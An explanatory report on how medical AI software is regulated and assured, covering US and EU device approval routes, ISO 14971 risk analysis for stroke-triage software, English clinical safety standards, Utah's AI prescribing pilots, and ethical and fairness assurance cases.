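| Route | Devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II, similar to something already on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Rules for this kind of device can give reasonable assurance |
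| Premarket approval | Class III, such as heart valves | This particular device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

A 510(k) is by far the easiest route after exemption. The maker picks an earlier device with the same intended use and shows that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This argues only that the new device is as safe as the earlier one, so it depends on how safe the earlier one is. That device may have reached the market by comparison with an older one, in a chain leading back to something on sale before 1976 that the FDA never reviewed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k), compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

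In February 2018 the FDA used its De Novo route to authorise stroke software from the company Viz.ai that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The company had compared its software with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans. The FDA's decision created a new class II category with its own "special controls". One of them requires a test set with enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different scanners, to estimate performance in each. Later makers can file a 510(k) and compare their software with a product in this category. They have to meet the special controls, but they don't have to argue again that such software is worth having.

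The FDA has asked for explicit safety cases for one common device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including deaths, and makers carried out 87 recalls. One type of software fault made pumps register a single key press as several, so a pump could deliver a much larger dose than the nurse intended. The FDA's guidance, drafted in 2010 and completed in 2014, recommends that makers submit a safety assurance case covering hazards from software, electricity, the pump's surroundings and the way nurses use it. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not made safety cases a general requirement for devices.

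### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets 23 general safety and performance requirements. A device must perform as its maker intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Makers must reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike ALARP, this wording doesn't mention cost. According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, makers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the device overall.

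The maker then assembles technical documentation, which describes the device and its design, explains how it meets each applicable requirement, and includes the risk analysis and test results. These files contain much of the material in a safety case, but the maker organises them by requirement, so the reader has to work out how they combine into an argument. BSI, a large certification company, advises makers that vague statements of a device's purpose invite scrutiny, and that the wording must match exactly wherever the purpose appears. The match matters because if the stroke software's maker tests it for "ordering the queue" but sells it for "detecting stroke", the evidence supports a different claim from the one doctors will rely on.

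The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a critical review of the evidence from patients. It can use published studies, data from an equivalent device or its own trial. For implants and other class III devices, it generally needs a trial.

A notified body then examines the maker's quality system and documentation, and can refuse a certificate, though most devices in the lowest class are exempt from this step. European guidance lists software that analyses images to decide how to treat acute stroke as an example of class III, the highest class. Software that only reorders a queue might belong in a lower class, depending on what its maker claims for it. In the US, stroke triage software is in the middle class.

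Most notified bodies are private companies, and each maker chooses and pays its own. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 2010, when French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though a German notified body had certified its quality system for years. EU law now requires yearly audits of the maker and an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

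After sale, the maker must collect data on how the device performs and use it to update the risk analysis. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. Makers of higher-risk devices also write a safety report every year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lightening these rules, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*).

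### One hazard under ISO 14971

Device makers in the US and EU usually analyse risk with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. It is formally voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and the EU has harmonised it. Since February 2026, the FDA's manufacturing rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard that requires makers to manage risk throughout development and manufacture.

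Suppose that the maker of the stroke software analyses a network failure at night, when the radiologist may take the absence of flags to mean that no scan is urgent. ISO 14971 separates the hazard (the silent loss of flags) from the hazardous situation (a stroke patient whose scan waits behind others) and the harm (lasting disability). The maker estimates the probability of each step with invented but plausible figures:

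- The network fails four times a year for six hours, or 24 hours in total. At a hospital with 500 stroke patients a year, about 1.4 of them arrive during a failure (500 × 24 / 8,760).
- A quarter of these patients wait too long for a reading, which makes 0.34 a year.
- A third of those suffer lasting disability that prompt treatment would have prevented. That makes 0.11 a year, or about 1 in 4,400 stroke patients.

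The maker's risk management plan allows at most 1 in 10,000 for harm this serious, so the risk is too high. The maker looks first for a safer design. It changes the software so that every scan is labelled "not analysed" until the analysis finishes, and adds an alarm that sounds after 15 minutes without a connection. The failure now goes unnoticed for 15 minutes instead of six hours, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 105,000. The maker must check that the alarm works, and that it does not create a new risk by sounding so often that staff mute it.

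If a risk stays above the limit and further reduction is impracticable, the maker may accept it if the medical benefit is greater. The maker then judges all the remaining risks together and, once the software is on sale, checks its estimates against experience. A single hospital would see this harm about once in nine years and would probably never connect the harm to the network. Among 200 such hospitals, the original design would have left about 23 people a year disabled, so the maker needs reports from all of them.

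ISO 14971 leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the maker, which chose the limit of 1 in 10,000 here. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, it could have left the fault uncorrected. The FDA or a notified body can object, but neither has a table of probabilities like the one for aircraft systems.

### Hospital software in England

A maker can show that its software works well in general, but it doesn't know who reads scans at night in a particular hospital or how often the network fails there. England has one standard for makers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use them, DCB0160. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes and controls, and a clinical safety case report, which argues that the system is safe enough. They also require a named clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician trained in this work. The maker can reuse one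 safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own for every system.

These standards overlap with device law. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that ISO 14971 covers risks to patients, users and the environment, while DCB0129 covers only clinical risks to patients. A maker whose stroke software counts as a device and runs in an English hospital needs to follow both.

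The National Health Service (NHS) introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. Their legal basis is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally told health bodies to "have regard to" such standards. According to NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards*, providers could therefore decline to comply if they had a justification. Parliament has since strengthened the section. Under the present text in *Health and adult social care services*, Part 9 of the Act, anyone to whom a standard applies must comply unless they have a waiver, and a standard can now apply to IT suppliers.

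The first of these changes took effect in July 2025 and the second in February 2026. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies are still only required to "have regard to" the current versions of these two standards, and that future versions will probably use the stronger powers. The consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

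Even if following these standards were a firm duty, no outside body would have to judge the safety case, as one does for oil platforms. In an English hospital, the safety officer who approves the case usually works for the organisation that wants to use the software, and no regulator has to read the case first.

### How many systems have a safety case

For years nobody knew how many hospitals followed the standards. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Of these organisations, 204 replied and 178 said how many digital systems they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. The researchers counted a product once for each organisation that used it, because each organisation needs its own safety case.

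Only 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases, and 70.1% had neither. These percentages cover slightly different groups of organisations because some did not answer every question. In the typical organisation, about a quarter of systems had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 systems, so an organisation can comply even with many systems.

The data have weaknesses. The organisations reported on themselves and disagreed about what counted as a system. Some NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, listed three systems and one listed 1,115. Oskrochi and colleagues did not check the quality of the safety cases, and say some are barely altered templates. Oskrochi and a co-author also sell clinical safety services, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. But most of these problems would not make compliance look worse than it is. Organisations that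 forgot systems probably forgot the ones without paperwork, and poor safety cases were still counted.

A system without a safety case is not necessarily dangerous. A council of safety officers argued in 2024 that the risk from old systems is probably lower if they have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues give reasons to doubt this argument, which resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, went uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected more than 260,000 people. Doctors could not easily notice the error because the wrong scores looked like ordinary ones.

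A follow-up by the same researchers looked for the causes. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports its findings from August 2026: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective checks, and safety officers who also have another job. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and the average trust in the first study had 107 systems. On those figures, each full-time officer would have about 80 systems and fewer than three working days a year for each.

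Procurement was another weak point. The NHS guidance on ISO 14971 describes DCB0129 checks as routine when hospitals buy software, but Oskrochi and colleagues found no evidence of a DCB0129 safety case for about three-quarters of deployments. One organisation told them it didn't ask suppliers for the safety case because they "should provide this by default".

In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with people who work with the standards, and all 11 supported keeping the requirements mandatory. They also called current enforcement insufficient and asked for clearer consequences. England's experience shows that detailed requirements for argument and evidence can have little effect on many of the systems they cover when nobody checks that the requirements are met.

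### Models that change and hospitals that differ

Device law developed around products that stay the same after approval. If the maker of the stroke software retrains its model on new scans, the result is a different product, and a significant change normally needs a new 510(k). A maker that significantly improved its model every three months would normally have to apply four times a year.

In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its original application which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For the stroke software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version misses no more than 4% of strokes on a fresh test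 set and does no worse on images from any existing scanner. The plan could not allow the maker to turn the software into a detector of brain tumours, because that would change its intended use.

The fresh test set matters because if the maker retrains the model 20 times, tests each version on the same 500 scans and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly due to luck. Under the plan, the regulator assesses the procedure for changing the product in advance, instead of assessing the changed product, much as European air traffic authorities approve a provider's procedures for managing changes.

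An unchanged model can also perform differently in a different hospital. Suppose the stroke software flags 96% of scans that show a stroke and 5% of those that do not. In a specialist centre where 20% of scanned patients have had a stroke, it produces 192 correct flags and 40 false ones per 1,000 scans. In a general hospital where only 4% have had one, it produces about 38 correct flags and 48 false ones. Most flags there will be wrong, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

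Real differences between hospitals can be larger. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. This supports the English idea of writing a separate safety case for each site, at least where someone has time to do it.

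Some evidence suggests that the English method can be applied to AI. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2020), Shakir Laher and Mark Sujan describe a trial of DCB0160 on an infusion pump that would adjust insulin doses by itself in intensive care, which they compared with ordinary nursing practice and a partly automated system. The main hazards, such as an overdose, were the same at every level of automation, but their causes shifted from people to technology. Automation also introduced new problems, such as nurses trusting the pump too much or having to take over without warning. Laher and Sujan found the process applicable, but their analysis was preliminary and done on paper, with no autonomous pump in use, and the NHS body behind the case study also used the standards to assure systems.

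Generative tools are harder to fit into the current standards. Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. If it writes that a patient has no allergies when she said she was allergic to penicillin, another doctor may later prescribe the drug. The maker can't test every possible output. Two correct summaries of the same conversation may also share hardly any words, so people have to grade the results. NHS England says the standards do not adequately address the risks of some technologies, including AI and these "ambient voice technologies".

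Surveillance after sale could catch some of these problems, and Great Britain tightened its surveillance rules for devices in June 2025. But the rules do not apply to devices that hospitals make in-house, according to *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, guidance from the MHRA, the British device regulator. A hospital that trains its own stroke model would follow separate guidance.

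### Utah's staged supervision

In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system issues prescriptions to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's software can prescribe acne treatment under three stages of physician supervision. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The software does not treat severe acne and can choose only from approved topical treatments. Restricting it to a short list of possible outputs removes much of the difficulty with generative tools.

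| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case after the software has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample |

Accounts differ on how often the reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Lund's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly in the second stage, then a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events,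 and get the state's written approval.

Few schemes for wider trustworthiness have anything as definite as these thresholds, but the thresholds are weak statistical tests. Software whose recommendations physicians would accept only 92% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% among the first 100 patients. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. Creams for mild acne rarely cause serious harm, which protects patients more than the thresholds do and means the software would probably pass this second test whether or not it prescribed well.

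The Utah Department of Commerce calls the arrangement "regulatory mitigation", a temporary release from state rules while officials watch the results, and says that it is not an endorsement of the technology. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the scheme, both helps companies introduce AI and decides whether they are doing so safely. Lord Cullen objected to a similar combination of roles after Piper Alpha.

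An earlier Utah trial lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It pointed out that the board has only an advisory role, and that the AI office can change or cancel the trial if it misses its safety benchmarks. The American consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

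Federal law may also apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. Congress has exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. But the exemption is for software that advises health professionals, and it excludes software that analyses medical images. Software that examines patients' faces and prescribes to them directly would not easily qualify.

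### Fairness, privacy and explanation under these rules

Device regulators examine differences between groups of patients when those differences affect accuracy. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, reached the American market mainly through 510(k)s. In 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed an acceptable level of 92% to 96%, the blood test found dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In January 2025 the FDA proposed that makers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from 10 people under its earlier guidance.

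The FDA could act because the unequal readings were also wrong and put patients at risk. Weighing benefit against risk can still hide unfairness. If the stroke software brings earlier treatment to 100 patients and later treatment to five, the benefit may well outweigh the risk, even if all five belong to the same minority. Nolla's announced thresholds likewise concern agreement and harm across all patients, without separate figures for different skin tones.

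The Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?* notes that official guidance acknowledges that Europe's medical device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. It warns that without further rules, patients may not get systematic checks for bias. People disagree about whether the EU AI Act should require those checks.

Requirements for security are firmer than those for fairness. Since 2023, American makers of devices that connect to the internet have had to show reasonable assurance that they are secure, and the FDA can refuse an application that lacks the required information. Privacy is mostly outside the scope of device approval. Other laws may require makers to protect patients' data, but the FDA does not weigh a loss of privacy against a medical benefit. English hospitals buying software can ask about data protection through the Digital Technology Assessment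 Criteria, a questionnaire that includes DCB0129. NHS England recently cut the number of questions in it by a quarter.

Under American law, software that advises doctors can be exempt from FDA review if, among other conditions, it lets them independently examine the basis for its recommendations. A maker may therefore provide explanations to avoid having to prove that its product is safe and effective. The maker does not have to demonstrate to the FDA before sale that doctors on a busy ward actually read those explanations.

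## How people have tried to assure fairness, autonomy and other wider properties

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of York have adapted the safety case by changing its top claim from "the system is acceptably safe" to "the system is fair" or "using the system is ethically acceptable". The argument keeps the same structure, but people first have to agree on what the new claim means, and much of the evidence concerns how the team behaved while building the system.

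### Ethical assurance

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a cycle in which a project team reflects on its goal, acts to achieve it, and then justifies its claim to have succeeded. The paper illustrates this with an invented hospital tool that estimates how likely new patients are to deteriorate.

The team starts by defining its goal. "This tool is fair" is too vague because it doesn't specify the kind of fairness. A better version states that the use of this tool by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity, with notes defining the tool, the setting and "health equity". The definitions depend on the project. For example, explaining the tool's results means something different for adults choosing a cancer treatment than for psychiatric patients who can't make their own decisions.

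The team then reviews every stage of the project, from planning and data collection to use and retirement, for anything that could undermine the goal. For example, some people may live too far from a clinic to get tested, so the records understate how ill they are. The team could ask clinicians and social care workers who know the area to look for this bias. It would then claim in the assurance case that an expert panel had independently assessed the data, and cite the panel's report. This claim covers only the team's conduct, so the case also needs claims about the tool's performance to show that the tool treats patients equally.

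The hardest part is the warrant, the reason why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the team trained its model under a mathematical constraint that limits differences between groups, and the test results satisfy the constraint. Those results support a claim of fairness only if the constraint is suitable. In Burr and Leslie's sample warrant, a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after discussion. In a British safety case, the corresponding step could refer to HSE's published limits on the risk of death. The fairness warrant depends instead on how well the discussion went and who took part, and the company probably chose the participants.

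Burr and Leslie expect the objection that companies will use such cases as cover for unethical projects. They reply that a written argument exposes weak reasoning to challenge. That is true if outsiders can read the case and have the time and knowledge to question it, but they acknowledge that trade secrets and technical complexity often get in the way. They also say it is unclear whether the ALARP test for risk would work for ethical goals. Their method therefore gives a team an argument and a way to organise evidence, but no fixed standard for deciding whether the case is acceptable.

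### The Turing Institute's platform

The method now has free, open-source software, described in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an entry by the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York in the British government's collection of assurance techniques. Users build a diagram of claims and evidence step by step, and can start from templates and comment on cases that others have published. The entry warns that a good case may take a lot of time and organisational capacity because many people have to take part.

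*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a system that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The system's developers had records for 476,000 patients with diabetes and used those of 42,000. They chose the 20 measurements that appeared most often and filled gaps with the average from other patients. They picked types of model that were common in diabetes research and judged them by the default measures in their software package.

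None of these choices is obviously unfair, but each needs a justification that an ordinary accuracy test would not require. For instance, if clinics record body mass index less often for one group, filling the gaps with averages makes that group's patients look more typical than they are. A fairness case would have to show that this did not make predictions worse for that group, and that the 42,000 patients resembled those left out.

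Kaas and colleagues also consider fairness to the doctors who use the system. A hospital might expect doctors to teach themselves how to use it, watch for declining performance, and take the blame when they wrongly accept or reject its advice. Comparing error rates between groups of patients would not reveal these demands on doctors.

The diabetes study shows how to build a fairness case, but it does not report anyone using one to decide whether to deploy the system. In a more technical application, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses the platform for a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of British airspace. The case contains an argument that the simulation is accurate, but no ethical claim. The companion paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), explains that researchers use the simulation to train AI agents for air traffic control,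 and that air traffic management has no comprehensive framework for assuring such twins.

Officials have shown some interest. The University of York names the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit as a partner in the platform, and the project behind *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) held a workshop for regulators and policymakers. The ICO, itself a regulator, has gone further by including sample fairness claims in its guidance. But helping to develop or recommending a method is a much weaker commitment than refusing a product that lacks a sound case.

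### The York argument pattern

Burr and Leslie let each team choose its goals. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) instead provides a template, called PRAISE, in which the top claim is always that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable. "Ethically acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. The definition comes from social contract theory, which justifies rules by what free and equal people would agree to.

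The template has modules for four principles familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth module, on transparency, supports the others by giving people the information they need to check the claims.

Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The writer of the case begins with the benefits, listing who gains from the service, how likely each gain is and how much it matters to that group. The next module does the same for harms, including injury, loss of privacy and loss of work. In the autonomy module, the writer examines whether the service manipulates or deceives the people most directly affected, whether it responds to considerations they would endorse, and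 whether they can give or refuse consent and stop the vehicle. A woman travelling alone at night, for example, might not want the car to pick up a group of drunk men.

Each of these modules produces a table, which the template calls a matrix. Put together and simplified, the entries for the robo-taxi might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Possible limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
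| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Crashes, anxiety, loss of privacy | The car may take on strangers or be hard to stop |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the cars, poor detection of groups missing from the training data | No easy way to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides them | Loss of work | Little say in the decision |
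| Makers and operators | Income | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not considered |

The justice module uses these tables to compare the groups. The writer must first rule out unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk but gets no benefit. The taxi drivers in this table are such a group, so the city or the operator would have to offer them something, perhaps retraining. The writer then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance because wheelchair users can't get into the cars.

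Finally, representatives of the groups and a team of specialists discuss what remains. They compare their intuitions about the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and propose changes until everyone can accept the result without compromises they find unpalatable. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. In the robo-taxi example, residents might accept the service if the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service when pollution exceeds an agreed level. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to attend so that the most powerful participants don't dominate.

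The rule about unacceptable combinations is the closest the template comes to a firm acceptance criterion. Porter and colleagues assume that nobody should deploy the system if the writer can't eliminate these combinations. A reviewer could apply this rule without very precise measurements, since it is fairly easy to see when a group gets no benefit.

A taxi driver who rejects the service can block it only if the rejection is reasonable, and someone else has to judge that. Porter and colleagues say the main practical limitation is that they have not yet defined how to measure things like psychological harm and limits on autonomy. They also leave open who the tables should include. Adding the people who mine the metals for the cars, or future generations who live with the environmental damage, could make the case unmanageable, but leaving them out could make a harmful service look acceptable.

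### The trial with a telephone assistant

The template's first trial on a real system involved Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients to discuss their symptoms. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) report in *Ethics in conversation* that 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. Its most established use is calling patients after cataract surgery to identify those who need to speak to a clinician.

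The participants were mainly the paper's authors, some from York and some from Ufonia, the company behind Dora. They held four workshops on different parts of the template and considered patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer. They planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later.

There was reasonably good evidence of the benefits to patients and hospitals. In one study, Dora identified 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist thought needed attention and correctly cleared 86% of the others. In routine use, 60% of the 742 patients who completed a call then needed no appointment with a clinician. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of nine out of ten when asked whether they would recommend it.

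The evidence about clinicians was much weaker. Dora might give them time for more skilled work, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and make them more likely to burn out. Trainees might lose the practice they get from routine calls. Individual clinicians generally can't choose whether their hospital uses Dora, and can't step in when it is calling 80 patients at once, but they might still be blamed for a mistake. Kaas and colleagues could not determine whether the expected benefits would occur or whether Dora affected how clinicians interpreted patients' data.

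The workshops also discussed patients who don't speak English well or struggle on the telephone. Dora may make their care worse, but it may also free clinicians to see them sooner. Participants suggested offering a call from a person instead, giving patients a number to ring if they have concerns, and clarifying who is responsible when something goes wrong.

They found no clearly unacceptable combination of benefits and burdens, provided that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". But they had not settled whether the limits were undue, so they had not established the top claim. Dora was already in routine use, and the trial gave no one the power to suspend it until the question was settled.

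Kaas and colleagues conclude that the template brought out issues that people might otherwise have missed, especially the risks to clinicians. This is plausible, and the fact that Ufonia's staff helped to identify problems with their own product gives it some support. But the study had no comparison group. Four long meetings with a good checklist might have revealed the same problems, and frontline clinicians could probably have described some of them quickly.

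### A fairness claim for the stroke software

The stroke software's safety argument relied on a test in which it missed 80 of 2,000 stroke scans. Suppose it missed 48 of the 1,600 scans from patients in the ethnic majority (3%) and 32 of the 400 from minority patients (8%). These rates are the same as among the hospital's own patients. If a quarter of missed strokes lead to late treatment, three of the hospital's 400 majority patients and two of its 100 minority patients are treated late each year. The difference between the groups doesn't affect the safety case, because the total is still five.

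Fairness has several mathematical definitions, which often conflict. Suppose the hospital consults patients and radiologists, and they decide to compare miss rates and allow a gap of at most two percentage points. The top claim is that version 3.1 treats stroke patients in the two groups fairly when it orders the queue in this hospital. The argument beneath it might contain these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | State of the evidence |
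|---|---|---|
| Patients from both groups helped to define fairness and set the limit | Minutes, a list of participants, a record of objections | Available, though the participants may not represent other patients |
| The training labels do not repeat old diagnostic errors | Specialists recheck a sample against patients' later records | Partial, because patients whom doctors never sent for a scan are missing |
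| The miss rates differ by at most two points | Test on 2,000 scans | Available, but it contradicts the claim |
| Missed strokes wait equally long in both groups | Queue records from the eight-week trial | Missing, since the trial probably included only one missed stroke in the minority group |
| Radiologists do not take unfair blame for missed strokes | A written policy on responsibility | Missing until the hospital writes the policy |
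| The hospital will notice if the gap grows | A monitoring plan with a named person in charge | Plan available, but a few misses a year may not reveal a change |

The third claim is false, so the fairness case fails even though the safety case succeeds. The maker could respond by training the software on more scans from minority patients. Suppose a new test of the same size then finds miss rates of 3% and 4%. The gap is now one point, but with only 400 scans from minority patients, its 95% confidence interval extends to about three points, so the test does not show that the gap is within the two-point limit. If the measured rates stayed the same, the maker would need about 4,900 stroke scans from minority patients to show this, and this hospital would take 49 years to collect them. Several hospitals could pool their scans, but the maker would then have to show that the results applied to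 this hospital's scanners and patients.

A worse way to close the gap would be to degrade the software until it missed 8% of strokes in both groups. The miss rates would then be equal and the fairness claim true, but the software would miss 40 strokes a year and delay treatment for ten patients, which is above the hospital's limit of eight. A fairness claim therefore needs a safety claim beside it. Kaas and colleagues warn in the diabetes study that developers can easily game statistical measures of fairness.

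Another option is to make the software flag scans more readily for everyone. This would probably catch more strokes in both groups, but it would also produce more false flags. Patients whose scans the software does not flag, such as someone with bleeding in the skull after a fall, would then wait longer. Somebody has to decide how much delay for those patients is acceptable in exchange for fewer missed strokes and a smaller gap between the groups.

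### One case or several

This decision affects both safety and fairness, so the hospital needs to know whether to record it in one assurance case or two. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) favour a single structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The structure has an ethical argument based on the York template at the top, then safety arguments for each system, then arguments about the AI models inside them. John McDermid, who co-wrote both the York template and the BIG argument, also linked safety to ethics and sustainability in a 2023 paper with Simon Burton and Zoe Porter.

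The best reason for assuring safety and other properties together is that claims about them depend on each other. For example, a hospital may rely on radiologists to catch mistakes made by software. If the radiologists aren't really free to disagree with the software, their loss of autonomy also weakens the safety case. Habli and colleagues also point out that avoiding harm is itself an ethical duty, and that judging whether a risk is acceptable involves asking who bears it and who benefits.

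A single structure also makes it harder to overlook the side effects of a change. With separate safety and fairness cases, the fairness team could change the threshold at which the software flags a scan while the safety case still cited tests of the old threshold. Each case might look sound on its own, even though the two described different versions of the software.

The examples in the BIG paper also show that some parts are more developed than others. For a satellite that detects wildfires, the safety requirements include locating a fire to within 200 metres, alerting the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identifying 95% of the active fires in its images. For a robot that helps people to dress, the ethical concerns include "respectful treatment" and limiting intrusion on the user's personal space. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for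 turning such principles into concrete requirements, and suggest one that converts them into formal rules.

This unevenness is a reason to keep the cases separate. An engineer can test whether the satellite finds 95% of fires, but a dispute about respectful treatment could continue for months. If one case covers both, the dispute may delay a useful safety approval, or reviewers may get used to approving cases with important questions unresolved.

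Separate cases also make it harder to trade safety for other benefits without readers noticing. Suppose a new version of the stroke software protects privacy better but increases the number of patients whose treatment is delayed from five to nine a year. A separate safety case would fail, because the limit is eight. In a combined case, the writer could argue that the overall balance was acceptable, and a busy reader might see only that conclusion. Porter and colleagues partly guard against this by letting only "tolerable" risks into the final comparison. But they also say that overriding benefits may justify exposing people to some risk, so a determined writer could argue for a higher limit.

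A regulator that approves oil platforms or automated cars has the expertise and legal power to judge safety. If it received a combined case with strong evidence on safety but weak evidence on fairness, it might have no legal basis for refusing the case, and its approval could look like an endorsement of the whole case.

Under York's guidance on machine learning, developers should treat properties such as usability as safety requirements only if they affect safety, according to a passage quoted in *Ethical assurance*, the published version of Burr and Leslie's paper. Several people co-wrote both this guidance and the BIG paper. The two positions are compatible because the BIG structure keeps safety in separate modules with their own claims and evidence. The dispute is mainly about whether a conclusion that a system is ethically acceptable overall should be able to outweigh a failure in a safety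 module.

The hospital probably should not combine safety and fairness into a single conclusion. Burr and Leslie describe several ways to relate two goals. In one, each goal has its own top claim, but the two share some supporting claims. For the stroke software, the safety and fairness claims could both rely on the same test results, so any change to the software would require reviewing both claims again. Each claim would keep its own limit and reviewer, and a joint record would explain decisions that affect both. This takes more work than reaching a single conclusion, but it lets the hospital make trade-offs openly without weakening the safety limit.

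### Checklists, audits and certification marks

A small company may find all of this too expensive and use a checklist instead. Checklists are quick and remind people of things they would otherwise forget. *E-LENS* (2025) combines the two methods by turning an ethics assurance case into questions for the supplier and compiling the answers and evidence into a report. Among other things, it requires the supplier to provide explanations of the model or its outputs. A supplier could meet this requirement with an explanation that no radiologist understands, whereas a full assurance case should include evidence that radiologists can use the explanation. But the Nimrod safety case also became a paperwork exercise, so using an assurance case doesn't guarantee careful thought.

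In an algorithm audit, someone examines a system's data, behaviour or documents for problems such as bias. Burr and Leslie object that audits tend to come too late, after the team has made the important choices. If the stroke software's training labels repeat old diagnostic errors, the team can correct them with much less work if it finds them before training.

Audits are valuable because an outsider can look for what the maker left out. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The company replied that its scores were fair by another measure. According to Kaas and colleagues, the company has not made public the system or its reasons for choosing that measure. An assurance case would have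 required the company to explain its choice, but the company could still have left out the unfavourable comparison. Audits and assurance cases therefore work best together, with the auditor testing the claims in the maker's case.

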